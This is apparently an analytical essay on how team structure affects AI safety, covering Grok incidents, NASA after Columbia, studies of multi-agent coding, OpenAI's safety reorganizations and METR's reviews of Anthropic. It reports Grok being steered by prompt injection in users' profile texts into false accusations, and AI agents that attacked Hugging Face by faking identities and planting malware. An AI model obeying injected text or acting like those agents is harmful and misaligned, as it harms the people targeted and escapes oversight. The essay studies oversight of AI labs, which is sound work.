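| **August 2026** | Gave some users gibberish | A temporary glitch, according to the Grok account |

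Managers knew what the product did, so the image scandal doesn't look like a communication failure. Masnick (2026), of the blog Techdirt, recounts that Musk joined in by having Grok make an image of him in a bikini, and threatened users with consequences only as coverage of the images of children grew.

The false accusations resemble the July 2025 incident because text written by X users again steered Grok's public replies. InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026) reports that Grok's output attributed the accusations to a "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. A chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but the report's description of the profile texts also supports this explanation. xAI's restructuring after July 2025 evidently hadn't stopped user-written text from steering Grok.

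xAI's status page showed no incident during the gibberish fault, according to *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці* (Сизов, 2026). Users noticed a problem that the company's own indicators didn't show, as had happened at Anthropic a year earlier.

Two lawsuits allege that xAI's leaders had warnings and didn't act on them. Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) covers a suit by the engineer Devin Kim, who says xAI fired him in September 2025, before a planned safety presentation to its leaders. In December 2026, MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reported the state's claim that the company ignored staff warnings about Grok. If these allegations are true, stricter review of prompt changes wouldn't have been enough, because the people in charge chose not to act on the warnings.

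## Deliberate reorganization in engineering firms and at NASA

After Grok's failures, xAI added checks on its prompts and code. A more ambitious remedy is to rearrange the teams. Software consultants have recommended this for more than a decade, mostly based on their own experience. NASA reorganized after losing the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, though more to make safer decisions than to produce a new design.

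### The inverse Conway maneuver

In the inverse Conway maneuver, a company arranges its teams to get the system design it wants. A company that wants ten independent services, for example, would set up ten small teams that can each work without consulting the others. Staff at the software consultancy Thoughtworks credit the idea to a 2010 article by their colleagues Jonny LeRoy and Matt Simons. Thoughtworks' *Inverse Conway Maneuver* (2015) listed it under "Trial" in the company's guide to new techniques.

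The usual examples are Netflix and Amazon. According to Thoughtworks' *Demystifying Conway's Law*, both companies have many small teams that each look after one part of the system throughout its life, which lets them release changes faster. The article argues that larger teams would have built bigger systems that were harder to change. That is plausible, but nobody knows what Amazon would have built with different teams. The article also cites MacCormack and colleagues' comparison of matched products, but that study didn't follow any company through a reorganization.

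Verraes (2022) points out in *Conway's Law Doesn't Apply to Rigid Designs* that companies often reorganize on this principle and still don't get the system they want. Verraes argues that a reorganization can only achieve what the existing design allows. If every change to an old program breaks five other things, new teams will spend their time asking each other for permission, and the program will stay as it was. A trained model is probably rigid in this sense, since the teams working on it all change the same weights however the lab is organized.

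### How well matched firms perform

Colfer and Baldwin found 64 studies of how firms perform when their organization does or doesn't match their product. The last column of this table is calculated from the other two.

| Match between organization and product | Performed well | Performed poorly | Share that performed well |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Close** | 21 | 6 | 78% |
| **Partial** | 20 | 0 | 100% |
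| **None** | 13 | 10 | 57% |

The results add up to 70, presumably because some studies reported more than one. In all ten failures without a match, the firm had divided its product into modules before it understood how the parts affected each other. Chrysler, for example, gave a supplier written specifications for the Jeep Cherokee's windshield wipers and left the design to the supplier. The supplier misunderstood some of the specifications, the design failed, and the two firms had to start again. On the second attempt, engineers from both firms met in person and phoned each other daily, and the design worked.

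A close match can also become what Colfer and Baldwin call a mirroring trap, in which a firm organized around its present design misses a change in how the design's parts depend on each other. They count five cases, including the aligner makers that Henderson and Clark studied. The case closest to a safety failure is from aviation, where firms relied on working relationships developed around an earlier design. The new design had flaws that led to two aircraft fleets being grounded.

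In partial mirroring, teams know about more of the system than they build. This takes more time than close mirroring, because people learn about parts they will never work on. Colfer and Baldwin recommend it where technology changes quickly. Such systems contain dependencies that nobody has listed yet, and someone who understands the neighbouring part may notice them.

The perfect record in the table is weaker evidence than it looks. Colfer and Baldwin suspect that it reflects how researchers choose firms to study, since researchers often look for best practice. Even in a random sample of 20, finding no failures would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. A bigger problem for an AI lab is that only two of the 20 studies were about work inside a single firm, while most were about firms and their suppliers. So the case for partial mirroring among a lab's own teams rests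 mainly on the argument about unlisted dependencies. I think that argument is good, but it is not empirical evidence.

Some firms did well by deliberately designing products whose structure didn't match that of their teams. Black & Decker built a range of power tools from standard components, and Sony did the same with the Walkman. Both companies made a modular design a top priority and had a close-knit team produce it, even though such teams tend to produce designs whose parts depend heavily on one another. Both changed the product without first reorganizing their teams to match it, which counts against the idea that reorganization has to come first.

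Other firms worked closely on connected parts without merging. Toyota, Honda and Nissan ran teaching programmes at their suppliers' factories and agreed on how to share the savings. Apple promised to buy parts from its supplier SCI for three years. Their contract also included promises that no court could enforce, meant to help each firm learn how the other worked. Such relationships take years to build and need a goal that both sides can reach only together. A lab and an outside evaluator might build such a relationship, but a one-off test before a launch gives them little time to do it.

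### Whether the design follows the teams

The inverse Conway maneuver assumes that if a company changes who talks to whom, the design will change too. In *An Evolutionary Perspective on Socio-Technical Congruence*, Betz, Moss and colleagues looked for evidence in 76 papers that cite Conway. Only 15 reported evidence for or against his law, and the papers examined whether teams and software matched but did not track the match over time.

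Betz and colleagues proposed a "rubber band effect" between an organization and its software. When the organization changes, the band stretches, and the software eventually changes until the two match again. A new software design can also pull the organization along. The researchers planned to use a company's records to find out how long this takes and whether a change could be violent enough to snap the band. They reported no results, and their study would have tested only part of the idea because it would have recorded people's teams and locations but not their communication.

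Their wording also makes the effect nearly impossible to refute. They say that the change will "inevitably" come but not when, so a program that hasn't changed after five years might still change in the sixth. If a design takes ten years to match its organization, the organization will probably have changed again by then. Ericsson, for example, started one large product in Sweden in 2001, added developers in India in 2004 and had moved all of the work there by 2010.

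### NASA after *Columbia*

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off *Columbia*'s external fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers wanted images of the damage, but managers cancelled a request to the Defense Department for help. The shuttle broke up during reentry on February 1, killing all seven astronauts. In its report that August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's organization and culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. Diane Vaughan, the sociologist who had studied the *Challenger* accident, helped write the report.

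Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to see these strikes as a maintenance problem. The engineers who worried about *Columbia* had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when normally someone would have had to prove it was safe. The safety staff who might have supported them depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding.

The board also found a gap that fits Conway's argument. NASA's office for integrating the parts of the shuttle covered everything except the orbiter, the winged vehicle that carried the crew. The foam came from a part the office covered and hit the orbiter. NASA had known for years that this could happen, so the dependency wasn't hidden. A better integration office might have analysed the danger properly, but managers would still have had to act on the analysis.

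NASA had tried to fix its organization before. After *Challenger*, a presidential commission recommended an independent safety office, and NASA created one at its headquarters. By 2003 that office set policy and gave advice but had no direct control over safety work in the shuttle programme.

The board's main organizational remedy was an independent technical authority. It would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements, and only it could grant waivers, which allow a shuttle to fly without meeting a requirement. It would decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board also wanted headquarters to control the programme's safety staff, and the integration office to cover the orbiter.

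NASA set up an Engineering and Safety Center in 2003 to do independent tests and analyses. The agency then made its chief engineer the technical authority. The chief engineer delegated that authority to "technical warrant holders", who each had the final say on a particular system or engineering discipline.

Under Michael Griffin, who became administrator in April 2005, NASA dropped the warrant holders and moved their authority to the engineering organizations of its field centres. Rules issued in 2007 divided it into engineering, safety, and health and medical authorities. The people who exercise these authorities may work alongside a project every day, but the project doesn't fund them, and they can take a disagreement up a separate chain of command as far as the administrator.

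In 2005 an outside task group accepted the authority on the basis of NASA's plan for it, though seven members added a statement criticizing NASA's leadership and culture. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported in *Human Space Exploration* that some officials working on NASA's new rocket and crew capsule held technical authority and also had programme duties. The same person could therefore be responsible for keeping to a schedule and for objecting to it. Fourteen years after the accident, the authority still formally existed but had lost some of its independence. The auditors recommended ending the dual roles.

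It is hard to say whether the reforms made flights safer. NASA flew the shuttle 22 more times after *Columbia* and lost no more crews. But it had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 flights without a loss would have been

(1 − 2/113)²² ≈ 68%.

The safe flights are therefore weak evidence of any improvement. NASA had also redesigned the tank and started inspecting the shuttle for damage in orbit, and these changes could explain an improvement even if the new authority had no effect.

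A more recent decision is slightly better evidence. In August 2024 NASA decided to bring Boeing's Starliner capsule home without its two astronauts because of doubts about its thrusters. Bill Nelson, then the administrator, said NASA had lost two shuttles because of a culture in which people couldn't bring information forward. The empty capsule landed safely, so nobody can show that the decision saved lives. But managers did accept a costly and embarrassing delay when nobody had proved that the capsule was unsafe.

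### Knowledge or independence

Safety staff who work inside a project learn how it works and hear about problems early. They may also come to share the project team's deadlines and hopes. Staff in a separate organization can object more freely, but they may not know enough about the project to see what they should object to.

The chance of stopping a fault is the chance that somebody notices it multiplied by the chance that they then get the project to act. The numbers here are invented.

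| Where the safety staff work | Notice the fault | Get the project to act | Stop the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inside the project** | 80% | 40% | 32% |
| **In a separate organization** | 40% | 80% | 32% |
| **Alongside the project, with separate pay and managers** | 70% | 70% | 49% |

Moving staff from inside the project to a separate organization gains nothing here, because they lose as much knowledge as they gain in independence. A mixed arrangement, which NASA now uses, does better because it gives up only a little of each. In 2003 the board had found both weaknesses at NASA. The programme paid for much of the safety work, yet system safety engineers were cut off from mainstream engineering and had little effect on design.

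The mixed arrangement is also the easiest to erode. People who work alongside a project every day are the obvious candidates to fill its vacancies, and giving one person both jobs saves a salary. This may be how NASA ended up with the double roles the auditors found, though I know of no direct evidence.

### Written rules and automated checks

Companies can also try to make some conversations unnecessary. Open-source developers do this by reading each other's code, and OpenAI does it by using a program to scan for exposed chains of thought. A third option is to document the interfaces.

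Betz and colleagues describe a company where 57 developers in five teams used such interfaces as contracts. The interfaces gave the teams a common language but kept changing, and the teams had trouble fitting their parts together. Developers had too much information but still didn't know what other teams were doing. Like the requirements document at Pratt & Whitney, a written interface can leave out a dependency that its writers didn't know about.

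In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) tested how much a written specification helps when two AI agents each write half of a small program without communicating. One agent was instructed to store data in lists and the other in dictionaries, which look items up by label, so their halves would often clash. The table gives the average share of tests the finished programs passed.

| What the agents received | One agent wrote everything | Two agents wrote half each |
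|---|---|---|
| **Full specification** | 89% | 58% |
| **Little more than the names of the functions** | 56% | 25% |

A detailed specification more than doubled the pair's score, but the pair still did much worse than a single agent. The single agent had the advantage of seeing the code that set up the shared data, which was hidden from the pair. Chacón Sartori separated the two effects and estimated that coordination lowered the pair's score by about 16 percentage points and the hidden information lowered it by about 11. The conflicting instructions were deliberate, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary work.

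When the agents had the least detailed specification, 97% of the programs that an automatic check flagged for clashes went on to fail. The check's reports didn't help to repair them, though. A third agent that merged the two halves reached 89% with the full specification alone, and it did no better when it was also given the reports. That agent had both halves and all the instructions, so the result also supports putting one agent in charge of the whole program.

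This suggests that an automated check can replace a conversation if a rule already makes clear what to fix, as when a scan finds that a grader can read a model's reasoning. If the scan instead finds that two teams have made incompatible choices, somebody still has to decide which team will change.

### Mirroring among AI coding agents

Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, recorded every message and most file operations in 1,902 runs by teams of AI coding agents. All the agents ran on the same Claude model and could message anyone on their team. In one task, each agent held a piece of a shared specification, and in the other, each handled one or more steps in a chain of calculations.

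The task shaped how the agents organized their communication, which is the direction of mirroring that Thompson described. In teams of eight, the average agent exchanged repeated messages with 5.5 of its seven colleagues on the shared specification task, but with 3.0 on the chain task. The instructions may have encouraged this pattern, because they told most agents in the chain which step came just before their own.

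One longer chain produced invoices in eight steps. Teams of two and four agents succeeded in nine runs out of ten, but teams of eight, with one step per agent, failed all ten. Every failure involved when to round the figures. If two items each carry $1.004 in tax, rounding each one first gives a total of $2.00, while rounding only at the end gives $2.01. The agent that calculated tax had instructions to leave its figures unrounded, and the agent that formatted the invoices had instructions to round once at the end. In smaller teams, a single agent did both steps and could combine the two instructions.

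The teams discussed rounding in all ten failed runs, so a congruence score would probably have counted this interface as matched, even though nobody was responsible for settling how to round. Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments also suggested that ownership matters more than extra discussion. Calling one agent the coordinator made no reliable difference in Destefanis and Aste's runs.

When Destefanis and Aste required teams of eight agents to coordinate through shared files, the agents produced about 42% less text on the shared-specification task. They produced about 10% more on the chain task, where they were already passing their work along in files. In a repeat of the shared-specification task that included a planted contradiction, teams succeeded about 80% of the time whether files were compulsory or optional. Requiring files therefore reduced the amount of text on that task without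 clearly improving the results. These were small artificial tasks, and agents working on a real product might behave differently.

Agents could weaken mirroring among people if one developer can now do work that used to take several teams. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida, 2026) examined 25,264 code changes that agents had submitted to popular open-source projects. About 89% involved only one human. That person may understand both sides of an interface, or may approve a change to another team's part without asking anyone. The data are from May to July 2025, when the typical project had only one or two such changes, so they are weak evidence about companies where agents now write most of the code.

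*When AI Joins the Team!* (2026) found that software teams that used more AI reported more interaction between people with different specialties, although some participants felt they consulted their colleagues less. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis to test, extending Conway's law so that the structure of software also depends on which tasks people delegate to agents and what information the agents share. A good test would compare a company's software before and after agents took over much of the coding, but none of these studies did that.

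## How AI labs have reorganized their safety teams

After the *Columbia* disaster, NASA tried to make its safety staff more independent of the people who built and flew the shuttle. OpenAI has mostly done the opposite, moving safety staff into the groups that build its models. Google did something similar in 2024. Anthropic has separated the people who write its risk reports from those who review them, and has given outside evaluators desks in its offices. None of the three companies appears to have published a comparison of faults before and after any of these changes, so the case for each change rests on reasoning and a few incidents.

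### OpenAI's teams from 2023 to early 2026

In 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than they are, and pledged 20% of the company's computing power to it. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team, according to the technology news site TNW. Its remaining members joined other research groups, Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI said this would integrate the work more deeply into its research. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. On his account, more contact between teams wouldn't have helped much, because everyone involved already knew about the public pledge.

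By August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more researchers on the dangers of future AI who had left OpenAI, including the cofounder John Schulman. When researchers leave, their team also loses their contacts in other teams, a loss that doesn't appear on an organization chart.

OpenAI also added oversight of safety in 2024, the same year it dispersed its safety researchers. In May it formed a Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards and advise the board. In September the company made it a board committee that did not include the chief executive, Sam Altman, and could delay a release.

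In October 2024 OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AI as capable as people. The team's head, Miles Brundage, had resigned, saying that he wanted to work more independently and that neither OpenAI nor any other lab was ready.

OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months. It described the change as routine and moved the team's members to other divisions. *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026) connects this with the end of the Superalignment team, and TNW calls Mission Alignment that team's successor. The comparison is a little unfair because Mission Alignment mainly looked after the company's mission and culture, while Superalignment did technical research.

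One reorganization at OpenAI tried to close a gap between teams that had caused trouble. According to TechCrunch, chief research officer Mark Chen told staff in August 2025 that the Model Behavior team would join the post-training group, which turns a base model into a finished one. The Model Behavior team had found the sycophantic version of GPT-4o too eager to please, and Chen wanted its work closer to core model development.

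The closest thing to a before-and-after measurement of the merger at OpenAI is GPT-5's results on emotional reliance, which improved sharply between August and October 2025. But OpenAI had also written new tests and consulted clinicians, so the results can't show whether the merger contributed anything. GPT-5's better sycophancy scores can't reflect the merger's effect, because OpenAI had trained the model before it.

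### Safety joins research in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI merged safety and research under Mia Glaese, who reports to Chen, the head of research. The stated aim was to give safety a more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches. Chen's memo, quoted in the newsletter article *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, added that "we are training models at a much faster cadence". The article puts more emphasis on the fact that the most senior safety manager now reports to the head of research. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems, left at the end of the month.

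The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had also disbanded Preparedness, the team that assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) covers both the report and OpenAI's later denial. The Financial Times and OpenAI agree that senior staff now lead the work on separate subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. But OpenAI says the team still exists because these leads all report to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety.

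TNW originally complained that no single team had a complete view any more. Jain presumably has one, but one manager with many other duties is a weak substitute for a whole team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness for about five months, now works on the effects of self-improving AI.

OpenAI called the change streamlining. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests". Leike told the Financial Times that the company was ignoring safety in favour of products, much as he had said two years earlier. But in early August OpenAI slowed its next model because the model's hacking ability had reached a critical threshold. The new arrangement may have worked, or Preparedness may have done the groundwork before the change. OpenAI hasn't said who made the decision to slow the model.

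The last two columns of this table are inferences, because OpenAI hasn't published who worked with whom before or after each change.

| Change at OpenAI | Contact it may have improved | Gap it may have opened |
|---|---|---|
| **Superalignment dissolved, May 2024** | Long-term safety researchers and other researchers | No team with its own budget for controlling much smarter AI |
| **AGI Readiness closed, October 2024** | Policy researchers and the teams they joined | Advice to leaders on whether the company was ready |
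| **Model Behavior joins post-training, August 2025** | People who judge a model's tone and people who train it | A view of the tone from outside the training group |
| **Mission Alignment disbanded, February 2026** | Its members and their new divisions | A group that could raise concerns across departments |
| **Safety merged with research, July 2026** | Safety staff and people who decide on launches | A route to the top that avoids the head of research |
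| **Preparedness work divided by subject, July 2026** | Risk assessors and engineers in each subject | Risks that involve several subjects at once |

### Google DeepMind's two moves

In 2024, Google moved two groups into Google DeepMind, its main AI lab. In April its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that the responsible AI teams in Google Research would move there to be closer to where engineers build the models. Other responsibility staff went to the central trust and safety team. In October he moved the Gemini app team to Google DeepMind to speed up feedback and get new models into the app sooner.

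The second move put a model's developers and the people who turn it into a product in the same organization. This was sensible, because Grok's failures in 2025 happened after launch, when xAI changed the instructions given to a finished model. But the lab studying the model's risks is now also responsible for an app that competes with ChatGPT. A critic could fairly object that the responsible AI staff have better information but now report to a boss with more reason to hurry.

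Google's specialist testers still work outside the model development team and share only high-level findings with it. Google doesn't appear to have published figures on whether its reorganization led to fewer faults or helped catch them earlier.

### Embedding and independence when releases are frequent

Embedded staff know more, but independent staff can object more freely, as NASA's experience illustrates. This trade-off is sharper for a lab that releases models every few weeks.

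Chen's remark about cadence is a good argument for embedding. Suppose a separate team needs four weeks to learn how a new model works before it can assess it. That takes up 15% of a 26-week release cycle but 67% of a six-week one, so in the shorter cycle the assessors finish when engineers have little time left to fix anything. Staff who helped to build the model can start at once. TNW adds that a central team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them. An embedded assessor can raise a problem directly with the engineer responsible, and may have noticed it at the proposal stage.

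The same short cycles make independence more valuable, because a manager judged on the pace of research has more reason to let a problem pass. If Jain reports to Glaese, as the July structure suggests, a warning about hacking goes through Jain, Glaese and Chen before it leaves research. If each of them forwarded nine in ten serious warnings, only about 73% would leave research (0.9³). A separate team could take its warning straight to the board. It can also connect evidence from different specialties. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated with each other, faked identities and planted malware. A cybersecurity lead would recognize the malware, but the unauthorized coordination is more a matter for alignment researchers, so someone has to combine what the two groups find.

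Labs can both embed safety staff and give them a second route to the board. OpenAI's board committee could provide that route. It isn't clear from the company's public statements whether an embedded researcher can use it without a manager's approval.

### What a comparison would need

A fair test of a reorganization would count faults before and after it, and serious faults are rare enough to make this difficult. Suppose a lab has *n* serious faults in the year before a change, and the change halves them. The difference is *n*/2, and the random variation in that difference is about √(1.5*n*), if faults occur independently. For the difference to be twice the random variation,

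*n*/2 ≥ 2√(1.5*n*), so *n* ≥ 24.

If serious faults fell from ten in the first year to five in the second, the improvement could easily be luck. The lab would need about 24 in the first year and 12 in the second for luck to be an unlikely explanation.

To learn what a reorganization did, OpenAI would also need to keep its safety teams unchanged for two years. Mission Alignment existed for only 16 months, and Scandinaro ran Preparedness for about five. OpenAI has reorganized faster than anyone could measure the effects, and its models and tests have changed at the same time.

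The time between an employee's first warning and a decision about it might be a better measure of a reorganization than the number of near misses. Near misses are more common than serious faults, but embedded staff may notice and record more of them even if no more occur, which would make a good reorganization look like a bad one. A lab can calculate the delay from its own records without waiting for a serious fault. In the Hugging Face case, the leaders in charge still didn't know in July what staff had seen in late May.

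### Authors and reviewers at Anthropic

In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models are safe enough to use. One group writes a report, and a separate internal group, the Stress-Testing Team, criticizes it. For the April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic let that team read the passages it had removed from the public version. It gave the same access to technical employees more broadly, promised it to some outside reviewers, and said it would ask all of them whether the removals were appropriate.

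Internal reviewers have only modest independence. They didn't write the argument, so they have less reason to defend it, but they work for the same company and may share its mistaken beliefs. That may have happened with Opus 4 in 2025. Anthropic's Stress-Testing Team and METR, an outside group, were reviewing the same report, but Anthropic discovered its internal miscommunication about chains of thought only after METR asked for details. One case can't show that outside reviewers are generally better.

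Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes further changes to how the company governs and reviews these reports. It also includes a review by Claude. Because the report is about Claude, this review is not fully independent, but a capable model might still find real errors in the argument.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how many errors its internal reviewers find or miss, but having two sets of reviewers gives it an unusually cheap way to estimate this. Suppose the internal team finds 12 errors in a draft, METR finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. METR has then found half of the internal team's errors. If it is equally likely to find any other error, its 10 are about half of the total:

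total errors ≈ 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20.

Together the reviewers have found 16, so about four remain. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake.

The estimate works only if the two reviews are independent. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR a draft of the internal review, which gives METR useful context but also makes it more likely to find the same errors as the internal review. If the overlap rose to 8, the estimate would fall to 15, with only one error still to be found, and the process would look better than it was. METR could list the errors it finds before reading the internal review.

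### A factor just below two

A lab's tie to an outside reviewer, like any other tie, can be weak or strong. A weak one might consist of a single document. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. They call the review relatively lightweight. It depended on what Anthropic had thought to include in the risk report.

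METR had much better access when it studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's list of what Anthropic offered includes training metrics, test scores for internal models and the company's own forecasts, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

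The speed of progress matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly dangerous models, sets a threshold for it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets the threshold if progress is, or the company expects it to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

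In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research a lot, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company made this claim less confidently in its private report. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR used numbers in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

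METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that the public report had understated the acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

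The public sentence was technically accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but the measurements are far too rough to tell the two apart. METR's main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR's overall judgement that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before also relied on evidence that Anthropic removed from the published assessment.

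The private report included both the estimate and its uncertainty, but the public report left out the uncertainty. On the public evidence, this didn't happen because two teams failed to talk, and the Stress-Testing Team's independence didn't prevent it. Outsiders had little chance of noticing the omission by themselves. Mowshowitz points out that with only the released models, one could still argue that Anthropic had made a single jump and then continued at its old pace.

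The correction came on November 5, more than two months after the August report. In that time, a lab working at twice its earlier speed makes as much progress as it used to make in more than four months. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models. METR's review may have contributed, but Anthropic had said earlier that month that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

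METR's influence is clearer in an earlier case. When METR (2026) reviewed the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report, it agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. It then published an updated review that anticipated changes to the public report. There is at least a record of what an outside reviewer got changed in this case, unlike for any of OpenAI's reorganizations.

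### How independent METR is

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with ties like these would have to step aside.

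The essay came out in September, so the November reviews are a partial test of it. METR took no payment and publicly disagreed with Anthropic on a point that mattered to the company. Mowshowitz says METR's team hadn't expected to find much acceleration, so it wasn't just confirming what it already believed. This is decent evidence that close contact hadn't silenced METR. Staffing is a better objection. Checking one question at one company took two and a half people eleven weeks, or roughly half a working year for one person.

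Gyges is also right about authority. METR could publish its disagreement but couldn't make Anthropic change anything, and Anthropic controlled much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but METR says readers then have to trust it "much more than would be ideal".

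Anthropic announced better terms in October. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says that METR's team has started to receive employee-level access. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six people have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what they publish and can remove information only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of its models' design. METR may say publicly whether it considers a removal justified. The November assessments came out under a broader rule that let Anthropic remove any non-public information, so they don't show how the new terms will work.

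Embedding outside evaluators raises the same problem that OpenAI's critics see in embedded safety staff. After a year of working alongside the company's employees, the evaluators may know the company much better but be more reluctant to embarrass it. Anthropic compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. Unlike a bank, though, Anthropic can end the arrangement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, considers expertise and repeatable tests important alongside access. Repeatable tests would also let a second evaluator check METR's work, which would reduce the need to trust METR.

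### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported the first deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

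The companies therefore have to choose their auditors a month before the standards exist. An auditor who arrives early can learn how a lab works, but a company could also pick a firm that suits it and then argue for standards the firm already applies. The companies will presumably pay their auditors, as they pay financial auditors, whereas METR took no payment for its Anthropic assessment.

What the government accepts as an internal safety team also matters. OpenAI could probably point to specialists in several departments who report to a head of safety, but the Financial Times described much the same arrangement as the end of a team. If the government's standards require only a name on an organization chart, every company can comply without changing who talks to whom or who can stop a launch. The standards would be more useful if they required each lab to record when an employee first raised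 a serious concern, who decided what to do about it, and how long that took. Labs that started keeping those records in January could compare them with records from after their next reorganization.
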